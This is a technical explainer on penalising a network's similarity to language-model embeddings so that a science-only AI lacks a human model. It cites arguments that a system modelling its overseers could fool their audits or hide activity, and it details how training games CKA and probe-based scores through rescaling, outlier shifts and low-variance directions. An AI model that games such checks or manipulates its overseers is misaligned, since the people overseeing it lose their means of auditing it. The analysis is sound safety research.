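# Training penalties against similarity to language-model embeddings, and how they are gamed

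## What the penalty is meant to achieve

A similarity penalty is meant to produce a system that is good at chemistry or engineering but has no usable model of human beings. It is a term in the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) that grows as a network's representations become more similar to a language model's. A representation, also called an embedding, is the long list of numbers a network computes from an input before it produces an output. For example, if a network that predicts melting points is given the structure of caffeine, the 512 numbers that come out of its sixth layer are its representation of caffeine at that layer. The penalty uses language models for the comparison because their representations contain a lot of information about people, who wrote the text the models learned from.

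### Why build a system that does not model people

The AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant set out the motive for the penalty in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Much safety research tries to have AI systems infer what people value from what they say, approve of or do. The resulting system contains a human model, such as a component that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. Such approval is only a stand-in for what people would want on reflection, and the first problem they raise is the gap between the two.

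Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers test it in a sandbox on invented cities, and its designs look sensible. If the system has a good model of trains but little information about people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. If it also has an accurate model of the engineers, it may have fitted the design to their judgement, which is the only check they have. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit. It is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. They give the example of a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that the rising score becomes a worse and worse measure of what the student knows. Avoiding human models reduces the problem but does not remove it, because engineers who keep debugging a system until its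 designs look right are also selecting, more slowly, for designs that fool them.

The essay's second argument concerns bugs. An error in a system that pursues something abstract, such as solving puzzles, is likely to do less harm than the same error in a system whose objective refers to human preferences. The essay's example is an objective with the wrong sign. The argument also covers manipulation, since a system with a good psychological model of its overseers can much more easily hide activity from them or find a loophole they forgot. The audit argument seems stronger than the bug argument, because it applies even when nothing malfunctions, as long as the system is optimised against a human check.

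A later proposal, STEM AI, would act on this motive by training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internals, to check that the model's reasoning stays within those subjects. The approach is attractive because solving some purely technical problems, such as protein folding, would be very valuable on its own.

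The objections are serious, and Kumar and Garrabrant list several themselves. It is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on what people want, and explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about. Even puzzles reveal a little about whoever set them. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may simply be the best method. A STEM AI that never considers people could still build another model that does. Because it knows nothing about people, it also cannot help align later systems to them, so it might speed up technology without improving safety. A strict ban on human models may also rule out having people inspect and correct a system's reasoning during training, because their corrections tend to teach it about them. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model humans very well to the extent that doing so is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it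 is a bad one. The similarity penalty is for designers who have already decided against human modelling.

### Why leaving out human text may not be enough

The obvious first step is to keep human writing out of the training data. A penalty may also be needed because networks trained on different data might still arrive at similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of this idea, that networks with different data, objectives and modalities are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality.

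Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and counted how often the two kinds of model agreed on which items were nearest neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. They suggest that representations converge because few can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

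When two representations align, a simple function should map one to the other, so the designer may find it easy to translate between them. Huh and colleagues think it may sometimes be possible to find that function without paired examples. They cite earlier work in which a single linear projection connected a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images and answer questions about them. If the same held for a system trained on physics alone, a little exposure to text might be enough to connect its internal concepts to human ones.

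It is much less clear whether it would hold. Agreement between the vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real difference. They also restrict their argument to systems that do well at many tasks, since a special-purpose system may find its own shortcuts. Two networks also cannot share information that only one of them has had access to. For example, no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". This last limit favours the designer who simply withholds data, because the concepts such a designer most wants to exclude (belief, approval and deception) presumably leave little trace in measurements of molecules.

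However, narrowness alone does not prevent convergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) covers 59 models whose inputs are molecules, materials, proteins or natural language. Their representations aligned significantly, and more so as the models' performance improved. This is the closest evidence to the setting of STEM AI, but the models share a representation of matter. A chemistry model and a language model can represent the same molecules as similar even if the chemistry model represents nothing about people.

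Cutting the data that two systems share should make their representations less similar, but some similarity may remain if their tasks overlap. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks, from image classifiers to language models, and controlled how much data and how much of the task each pair shared. In one series, both networks saw identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits but with different labels, so that one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. Representations were more similar when the networks shared more data or more tasks, and the effect was strongest when both increased together.

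In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores by comparing them with scores from shuffled inputs. After the correction, convergence on measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the correction itself can cause this disappearance when researchers apply it to the best-matching pair of layers, so global convergence remains an open question.

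### The score and the goal

To write the penalty down, take a batch of N inputs and stack their representations at one layer into a matrix R, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. This is the definition that Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use in their survey of similarity measures. A second matrix, E, holds the reference embeddings, the language-model vectors from which the network has to differ. For caffeine, the reference embedding could be the vector that a language model produces for a one-sentence description of caffeine. The designer has to choose such a text for every input, and the penalty applies only to the inputs that have one. The loss is then

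$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, s(R_\theta, E)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, s is a similarity score, and λ is a number that sets how much similarity costs. With λ at zero this is ordinary training.

The score s can be centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pairwise similarities of the same inputs in the two representations. It can also be the accuracy with which a linear map predicts one representation from the other, or the share of nearest neighbours that the two have in common. The designer can also penalise the success of a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a given property from a representation. For example, a probe might use the melting-point network's vectors to predict whether people consume each substance for pleasure. If it does better than chance on new substances, the information is present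 in a form that the probe can use, though a different probe might still succeed if this one fails.

All of these are scores, and the designer's goal is something else, namely that nobody should be able to translate the network's representations into human concepts. The relevant quantity is mappability, which is how well one representation translates into another, given a stated class of maps and a stated amount of paired data. For example, one could fit a linear map on 1,000 molecules with their descriptions, apply it to molecules it has not met, and count how often the result lands nearest the right description. If $\mathcal{G}_n$ is the set of maps that someone could fit from n such pairs, and q measures the quality of the translation on new inputs, the designer wants

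$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}_n} q\big(g(R_\theta), E\big)$$

to be small. The score s comes from a single way of comparing two matrices, whereas the goal concerns the best map that anyone might fit later. Goodhart's law applies in the space between them.

The easiest way for training to exploit that space is a function-preserving change, a change to the internal representations that leaves the network's outputs the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study it in a network with two linear layers, which computes $W_2 W_1 x$ from an input x and has the hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

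$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The output is unchanged, but the hidden representation is now Qh. In the simplest case, Q doubles the activation of one neuron and the next layer halves the weight on it. Braun and colleagues even chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of the items in a small learning task into the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved the task.

Suppose that a linear map A translated h into the reference embeddings before h was replaced by Qh. The map $AQ^{-1}$ now does the same job, because $AQ^{-1}(Qh) = Ah$. Translation is still possible in principle, although the new map may be harder to fit from few or noisy examples. Yet a score that is sensitive to Q may have fallen sharply. With λ at 0.5, a drop in s from 0.9 to 0.5 takes 0.2 off the total loss. Training could obtain that reduction by giving up features that the task needs, which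 raises the task loss, or by a change of this kind, which does not. The formula does not distinguish between the two. The network's outputs would not reveal the change either, since, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations.

The original aim was a network without a human model, and even low mappability does not guarantee that. A network could pass the test and still predict human approval very well, using a code that no simple map connects to a language model's vectors. Low mappability would also create a problem for anyone following the STEM AI plan, which depends on people being able to inspect the model's internals. A representation that is hard to translate into human concepts is likely to be hard to inspect too.

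### How direct the evidence is

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv in 2026 found no experiment that penalises similarity to language-model embeddings to keep a system from modelling people. The searches did not cover the wider web or discussion forums, where much AI safety work first appears, so an informal trial may exist.

The closest experiments come from computer vision. *Exploring new ways* (2023) trains an image network to differ from one that is already trained, with the aim of getting models that make different mistakes. Its loss has the same form, task loss plus λ times a similarity score. A projection layer is trained at the same time to make the two networks' representations as similar as possible, so the new network has to differ in ways that the layer cannot undo. The two networks ended up with highly dissimilar representations.

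*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes an experiment that joined a trained vision network to itself through a linear layer and penalised CKA, a similarity score, at the join. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. This is good evidence that training can lower a similarity score with almost no loss of accuracy, but the experiment measured similarity to the network's own activations, not to a language model's.

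Work on language models offers only a related technique. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) adds a loss that pushes a language model's hidden states apart from one another, which slightly improved text prediction in GPT-2 small, an early and modest model. This loss spreads out one model's vectors rather than moving them away from another model's.

No one has tested whether a scientific model can satisfy a penalty on similarity to language-model embeddings and keep its skill, whether its representations could still be translated into language afterwards, or whether it would contain any less information about people. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from vision ensembles, fairness and privacy research on hiding personal attributes in a representation, and attempts to translate one embedding space into another.

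## Penalising CKA, and how CKA falls while the network computes the same thing

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a natural first choice for the score s. Researchers widely use it to compare networks, it doesn't require training a second model alongside the first, and it is differentiable, so it can be added directly to the loss. However, a network can easily lower its CKA score without changing what it computes. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which a representation varies most, so a network can lower its score a lot by scaling up one direction and reversing the scaling in the next layer.

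### What CKA measures

Take the network's representations R and the reference embeddings E from the previous section, subtract the mean from every column so that each neuron averages zero over the N inputs, and call the results X and Y. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The double bars with the subscript F stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ measures how strongly one neuron of the network varies together with one dimension of the reference embeddings. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries, so it is large when many features of one representation vary together with features of the other. The denominator contains the same kind of sum for each representation with itself, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

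Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA into the comparison of neural networks, and they read the formula in another way. The matrix $XX^\top$ is a table with N rows and N columns. It holds the dot product of every pair of inputs, which measures how similar their vectors are. The numerator of CKA satisfies

$$\|X^\top Y\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$$

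and the right-hand side multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two tables of pairwise similarities. Suppose the melting-point network gives similar vectors to caffeine and to theobromine, its close chemical relative in cocoa. If the language model does so too, that pair raises the score. The two representations can have different numbers of neurons, since the score compares only the tables.

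Rotating a representation or reordering its neurons leaves every dot product between inputs unchanged, so CKA stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number also leaves CKA unchanged, because it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Other invertible linear maps do change CKA. For example, doubling one neuron's activations while the rest stay the same changes the dot products between inputs, and therefore CKA.

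Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a score that invertible linear maps can change. They prove that a score that no such map can change is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. For example, with 512 neurons and 500 molecules, some invertible map turns almost any representation into almost any other, so the score would be the same for a trained network and for random numbers. They also argue that the relative size of directions is meaningful. Networks trained from different random starting points tend to develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and a score that ignores relative size would miss this.

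These are good reasons when the aim is to describe networks that were not trained against the score, but the same choice is a weakness under a penalty. A later layer can undo any invertible linear map, as the two-layer network in the previous section showed, so any such map that lowers CKA reduces the loss without changing what the network computes.

### From a measurement to a loss

Researchers have already used CKA as a training loss, both to increase similarity and to reduce it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work that trained vision networks to raise their CKA with recordings from macaque visual cortex. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) uses CKA to make the members of an ensemble differ from one another.

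Training works through the data in small batches, so the simplest version of the penalty computes CKA on the current batch. Small batches inflate it. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices with $P_1$ and $P_2$ features and N inputs, which simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}$$

For a network layer with 512 neurons, reference embeddings with 4,096 dimensions and a batch of 128 molecules, the formula gives a CKA of 0.88 even when the two matrices are unrelated. With 10,000 molecules it gives 0.12. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, which hold each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always large, and when features greatly outnumber inputs they outweigh the rest, so any two tables look alike. Features in real networks are correlated, which makes a representation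 behave as if it had fewer dimensions, so the inflation should be smaller in practice.

Murphy and colleagues found the problem in real data too. They compared two vision networks with recordings of human brain activity, then shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography, ordinary CKA was as high after the shuffle as before.

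This inflation depends on how the network spreads its variance, so it does not just add a constant to the penalised loss. A network that puts nearly all its variance into one direction behaves as if $P_1$ were 1, and the chance score in the example falls from 0.88 to 0.09. Training could lower the penalty this way without moving any feature away from the language model.

The usual remedy is to delete the diagonals. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, an estimate of a quantity called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how far two sets of variables depend on each other. The unbiased estimate, which *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) uses in a training objective, is

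$$\frac{1}{B(B-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\frac{k\,l}{(B-1)(B-2)}-\frac{2}{B-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right]$$

Here B is the batch size, and K and L are the two similarity tables. $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the sums of their i-th rows without the diagonal entry, and k and l are the sums of $k_i$ and $l_i$ over all rows. The first term compares the similarities between different inputs, and the other two together subtract the means. Debiased CKA replaces each of the three norms with this estimate, with square roots in the denominator. It ranges from −1 to 1, and in Murphy and colleagues' tests with random matrices it correctly stayed near zero.

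To measure a whole dataset this way, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) averages the estimates over many batches before dividing, so that the result does not depend on the batch size. *Objectives Matter* (2023) reports no noticeable difference for batches of 32 up to 1,024. A loss that uses only the current batch cannot average over many batches first. It also divides one noisy estimate by others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Debiased CKA is therefore still biased, although its largest error is gone. A designer who uses a CKA penalty should at least use this version, but it does not fix the problem in the next example.

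### Stretching one feature

Suppose that the features of X are uncorrelated and that feature i has variance $\lambda_i$. Make a copy, $X_t$, in which feature j is t times as large and everything else is the same. Because the features are uncorrelated, the matrices in the CKA formula are diagonal, and the factors of N cancel:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_t)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_i^2+t^2\lambda_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_i^2+t^4\lambda_j^2}}$$

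As t grows, the terms that contain it swamp the others. The numerator approaches $t^2\lambda_j^2$ and the second square root approaches $t^2\lambda_j$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_t)\;\to\;\frac{\lambda_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

With 100 features of equal variance, the limit is 1/√100, or 0.10. A fairly small stretch lowers CKA most of the way to that limit.

| Stretch factor t | CKA between the original and the stretched copy |
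|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

At t = 100 the two representations score as almost unrelated, although 99 of their 100 features are identical and the other differs only in scale. Dividing the next layer's weights for feature j by 100 cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same for every input. Dividing column j of the representation by 100 recovers the original, so a linear map that translated the original into human concepts still works after that division.

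The penalty compares the network with a language model and not with an earlier copy of itself, but the algebra is much the same. Write $x_j$ for the column of X that holds feature j. As t grows, the score against the reference embeddings Y approaches

$$\frac{\|Y^\top x_j\|^2}{\|x_j\|^2\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

which is the CKA between Y and feature j alone. The rest of the network drops out of the score. Training can therefore do best by enlarging whichever feature has least to do with the language model. In the melting-point network this could be a feature for how tightly the molecules pack in a crystal, which a one-sentence description seldom mentions. If that feature is uncorrelated with every dimension of the reference embeddings, CKA tends to zero. Any features that do match the language model, including any that predict what people think of a substance, stay exactly as they were.

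Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, limit the exact version of this trick. Their normalisation layers divide each vector by its own standard deviation. If training stretches a feature before that step, the division shrinks all the other features by an amount that varies between inputs, so no fixed change to the next weights can restore them. Residual connections add each layer's output to a running total that all later layers use, so a stretch at one point needs matching changes at many others. A transformer would probably have to learn an approximate version, in which one direction becomes large and the later layers adapt to it.

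The protection this gives depends on where the designer applies the penalty. Normalisation usually ends by multiplying each feature by a learned number. If the penalty applies just after that step, training can raise one of these numbers by a factor of t, divide the weights that take that feature as input by t, and leave the output unchanged.

Large vision networks can also be rescaled without changing the function they compute. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) rescales individual neurons in a way that provably preserves the function, and tests this on three networks pretrained on photographs. One of them is ResNet-152, which has residual connections and a form of normalisation that uses fixed statistics after training. Linear CKA was among the similarity measures tested, and none of the eight that returned a value scored the rescaled network as identical to the original.

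### Moving some of the inputs

A network can also lower CKA by moving the vectors of some inputs and leaving the others where they are. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove how far the score then falls. Start with a centred representation X and choose a subset S of the inputs to leave in place. Move every other input by a distance c in the same direction, a unit vector v. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

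$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{PR}}$$

In the first factor, ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place. The factor is 1 if half of them stay and close to zero if very few do. The second factor is the squared length of the average vector of the inputs that stay, divided by the average squared length of all the vectors. It is small when the inputs that stay are a mixed group whose vectors cancel out, and larger when they are a distinct cluster.

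In the third factor, $d_{PR}$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively uses:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are now the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 100 for 100 equal variances and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance. Davari and colleagues note that the ratio is usually far below the number of neurons.

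The result does not depend on the direction v. Once the shift is very large, the altered similarity table clearly shows only which of the two groups each input belongs to. CKA then measures how much of the original table this split explains, which is very little for most splits.

Suppose there are 10,000 molecules and the effective dimension is 16. If a random half of the molecules moves, the second factor is about 1 in 10,000, and the limit is about 0.0004. If the half that stays is a real cluster, such as the substances that are solid at room temperature, the squared length of its average vector might be a tenth of the typical squared length, and the limit is then 0.4. Training can therefore reduce the penalty most with a split that has little to do with the structure of the data. The network only needs to encode a yes-or-no fact about the molecule, such as whether it has an even number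 of carbon atoms, as a large shift in a direction that the next layer ignores. Davari and colleagues also point out that the next layer ignores the shift if its weights are orthogonal to v.

The theorem also covers a single outlier. If only one of the 10,000 molecules moves, and its vector was originally of typical length, the limit is again about 0.0004. The outlier has to move a long way to have this effect in a large dataset, but not in a batch. In a batch of 128 molecules with an effective dimension of 16, moving one molecule in a direction that none of the others uses lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.33 when its vector reaches ten times the typical length, and to about 0.11 at twenty times. Davari and colleagues observed the large-dataset effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Moving the vector of a single image far enough drastically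 lowered the CKA of the whole set.

Their last case is the most relevant to anyone who hopes a low CKA score makes a representation hard to read. Suppose a linear classifier separates two groups of inputs by checking whether each vector's dot product with a fixed vector w exceeds a threshold. Moving one whole group in a direction orthogonal to w changes none of these dot products. The same classifier still separates the groups with the same margins, but CKA falls as the theorem predicts.

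Davari and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, using the vectors of 10,000 training images. They fitted a classifier that was right about 91% of the time, then moved the vectors of one class at a time without crossing any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered vectors quickly dropped to zero, while a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy. In the melting-point network, a probe for whether people consume a substance for pleasure could likewise stay accurate while CKA falls.

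### Training networks to change their CKA

The changes to the representation so far have been made by hand. Davari and colleagues also examined whether training would find them. They began with a small convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, that classified 85.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They computed the CKA between every pair of its layers, then continued training with a two-part loss. One part kept the network's outputs close to those of the original, and the other pushed the CKA scores towards chosen targets. The weight on the second part fell whenever accuracy dropped by more than a set tolerance and rose again otherwise.

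When the target was low CKA between all the layers, accuracy fell only to 85.4%. The paper shows the resulting CKA scores as colour maps rather than numbers, so it is hard to state exactly how far they dropped. Average accuracy on images corrupted with noise, blur or fog fell from 66.0% to 65.5%. Training could also raise CKA with little loss of accuracy. Davari and colleagues also chose targets that formed pictures in the colour map, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The networks came close to these patterns with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

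The changes can carry over to data the network was not trained on. In a related experiment, wider networks learned to reproduce a narrow network's pattern of CKA scores. The resemblance remained when the inputs were microscope images of lymph node tissue instead of everyday photographs. So if a designer checks the penalty on fresh inputs, a low CKA score would not rule out a superficial change.

Davari and colleagues also examined a network trained to raise CKA between all layers. In this network, a set of points from a single class had shifted away from the rest in one direction. The loss did not specify this shift, which is the kind of change that the theorem describes. They show it only for a network whose CKA scores went up, so it suggests but does not establish that training lowers CKA in the same way.

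Lowering CKA reduced accuracy more in a small vision transformer, from 88.7% to 85.2%, while raising CKA reduced it by less than half a point. This fits the idea that normalisation and residual connections make it harder to lower CKA without losing accuracy, although the experiment did not isolate them as the cause. The task was also more demanding than the proposed penalty because it required lowering CKA between every pair of layers at once, and adjacent transformer layers share most of their content through the residual connections.

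*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* joined a network to itself and penalised a single similarity score, CKA. The network was a ResNet three times the usual width, trained on CIFAR-10. The joining layer started as the identity, so the combined network began with a CKA of 1 at the join and its original accuracy. With batches of 128 and a weight of 0.1 on CKA, the score fell below 0.7 in only two passes through the data, with almost no loss of accuracy. The general result held for a wide range of settings.

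The penalty lowered CKA from 1 to just under 0.7, a much smaller fall than stretching a feature caused, which lowered it to 0.10. Separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.10, after a fitted layer had matched them. By CKA, the penalised copy was therefore less similar to the original than two different networks usually are to each other after matching, but still substantially similar.

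The set-up probably limited the drop, because only the joining layer could change. The next layer was frozen and could not divide its weights to cancel a stretch, so the score could fall only through changes that the frozen layers could already handle. A penalty applied to a whole network would let the later layers adapt. The change was also a linear map, so its inverse recovers the original activations unless the map collapsed some direction.

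Both experiments used small image classifiers and compared a network with itself, whereas the proposed penalty compares a network with a fixed, external target. The stretched-feature calculation suggests that this should not make the CKA score harder to lower, because only one of the two representations has to change. But that argument is purely algebraic and doesn't estimate how much accuracy a chemistry model would lose.

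Work on editing representations after training provides similar evidence. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares methods for removing a concept on four image and text datasets. One method often changed the representation more, measured by linear CKA, yet preserved substantially more of the task performance.

### Information in the small directions

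CKA can also fail in the opposite way, staying high while a representation loses information that matters. This again happens because CKA gives so much weight to high-variance directions. In the example of uncorrelated features, each feature counts in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose 10 features have variance 10 and another 90 have variance 1. The 90 low-variance features hold 47% of the total variance, yet deleting all of them still leaves a CKA of 0.96 with the original.

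Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, show how much a real language model can store in such directions. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 neurons per layer, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a linear probe to tell whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. To judge whether a similarity score showed a real change, they compared it with the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

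By that standard, CKA did not detect a change until 97% of the components were removed, leaving about 23 of the 768. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Two other measures detected the change sooner. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining gap, detected it when about 85% of components were removed and accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which looks for pairs of directions that correlate across the two representations, detected it when about 55% were removed and accuracy was 75%.

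However, measures that react to small directions also tend to react to differences that come from the random starting point. PWCCA, for example, gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT than between the seventh layer and any other layer in the same copy.

This experiment deleted information rather than training against a score, but it has a fairly direct implication for a CKA penalty. Directions with little variance contribute almost nothing to CKA, so the penalty puts almost no pressure on them. A network could lower its CKA by rearranging its few highest-variance directions while keeping a model of human opinion in the many low-variance ones. In BERT, some of the information about sentiment lies in directions that barely affect CKA. Sentiment concerns whether a person liked something, which is close to what the designer wants to exclude.

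A high CKA score doesn't prove that two networks work the same way either. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) trained a small digit classifier with an extra loss that turned its neurons into specialists for particular digits. Although the neurons had reorganised, CKA between this classifier and the ordinary version stayed above 0.93 over a wide range of weightings of that loss, and accuracy hardly changed.

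### Whether a corrected or nonlinear CKA is harder to game

Debiasing is the easiest improvement to plain linear CKA, and it completely blocks one of these tricks. When a single outlier moves in a direction that no other input uses, only its dot product with itself grows. That product lies on the diagonal, which debiased CKA removes, so the score stays at 1. But two outliers that move together still lower the score, because their dot product with each other lies off the diagonal.

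Debiasing CKA does not help against the stretched feature. Debiasing corrects the error from having few inputs, but the stretch lowers CKA even with unlimited inputs. Davari and colleagues used the debiased estimate throughout their training experiments, so the small loss of accuracy in their convolutional network is evidence against debiased CKA too.

A nonlinear version replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives two vectors at distance d the similarity

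$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and researchers usually choose it as a fraction of the median distance between inputs. No similarity can exceed 1, so a distant outlier cannot dominate the table as it does in the linear case, but moving a large group of points can still lower CKA. Davari and colleagues generated two clusters of 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions and moved one away from the other. With σ at the median or half of it, RBF CKA soon fell below 0.2, as linear CKA did. With σ at a fifth of the median, RBF CKA did not change, because it depended only on each point's immediate surroundings. They caution that at this setting RBF CKA is much less informative and may capture only trivial relationships.

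Davari and colleagues trained a convolutional network to minimise nonlinear CKA between all its layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 84.3% with the bandwidth σ at 0.8 of the median, and to 81.7% with σ at 0.4. At 0.2 it was 85.3%, almost the same as for linear CKA. The four-point loss at 0.4 is the best evidence that a nonlinear score is harder to game, since it suggests that the network had to lose something useful to lower the score. But the result comes from one small network on one dataset, and accuracy does not fall steadily as the bandwidth shrinks. The theorem covers only linear CKA. Davari and colleagues expect that a network could learn equivalent changes for other kernels, but they did not prove it.

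Stretching one feature is also likely to lower CKA with an RBF kernel. Once the feature is large enough, it determines nearly all the distances between inputs, and a bandwidth tied to the median distance grows with it. The similarity table then reflects almost only that feature.

The designer could instead remove differences of scale before computing the score. Giving every neuron the same variance would cancel the stretch of a single neuron, but training could still stretch a combination of neurons. To prevent that, the designer would have to whiten the features, making them all uncorrelated and equal in variance. The score would then be unaffected by any invertible linear map. By the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues, practically every representation would then get the same score with 512 neurons and batches of 128, and training would have no gradient to follow. Larger batches solve that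 problem, but whitening also gives a direction of pure noise the same weight as the most important feature. The whitened score is close to a measure of how well a linear map can predict one representation from the other.

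## Penalising what a trained linear map can predict

A designer can also train a linear map alongside the network to predict one representation from the other, and raise the network's loss whenever the map succeeds. A map used this way is called an adversary. This penalty is harder to satisfy than one on CKA, because the map can learn to undo the stretching of a feature. In image classifiers, the penalty made some internal layers very dissimilar while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although it also changed some of the predictions.

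### How the training loop works

The clearest version of the method is in *Exploring new ways*, the vision experiment by Wald, Ulrich and colleagues introduced earlier. The new network and the trained reference network process the same batch of images. At one chosen layer, a linear projection P tries to reproduce the new network's activations R from the reference's activations E, so its prediction is $\hat{R}=EP$. For each neuron c, the explained variance measures how good the prediction is:

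$$R_c^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (r_{ic}-\hat{r}_{ic})^2}{\sum_i (r_{ic}-\bar{r}_c)^2}$$

The explained variance is 1 if the prediction is perfect, 0 if it is only as good as always guessing the neuron's average, and negative if it is worse than that. The similarity score s is the average explained variance over all neurons.

Training then makes two updates on each batch. One changes the new network's weights θ to lower its task loss plus λ times the score, and the other changes P to raise the score. Together they approximate the problem

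$$\min_\theta\,\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\max_P\, s(R_\theta, EP)\Big]$$

In the melting-point network, P would be trained to predict the 512 activations at the sixth layer from the language model's vector for a description of caffeine. The penalty rises as P's predictions improve, so training has to change the layer to reduce it.

### What the map can undo

Multiplying one neuron's activations by 100, which lowered CKA to 0.10 in the earlier example, does not lower the explained variance once P has adjusted. P multiplies its prediction for that neuron by 100 too, so the neuron's squared errors and variance both grow by a factor of 10,000 and their ratio stays the same. If P already predicts the whole layer perfectly, applying an invertible linear map Q to the layer does not lower the explained variance either, because $R=EP$ implies $RQ=E(PQ)$.

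Prediction is usually only partial, though, and a network could then lower a score averaged over neurons without losing the predictable information. Suppose one neuron holds a feature a that the reference predicts perfectly, and another holds a feature b that it cannot predict at all. If the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average score is 0.5. Training could replace them with 10b + a and 10b − a. The predictable part is then 1/101 of each neuron's variance, and the score falls to about 0.01. The next layer can still recover a by subtracting one neuron from the other and halving the result, so the network's output need not change. Wald and colleagues do not report a test for this, so it is unclear whether training would produce this change.

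The designer can close this gap by reversing the map, so that it predicts the reference embeddings from the network's activations. As shown earlier, such a map can compensate for any invertible linear change to the network's representations.

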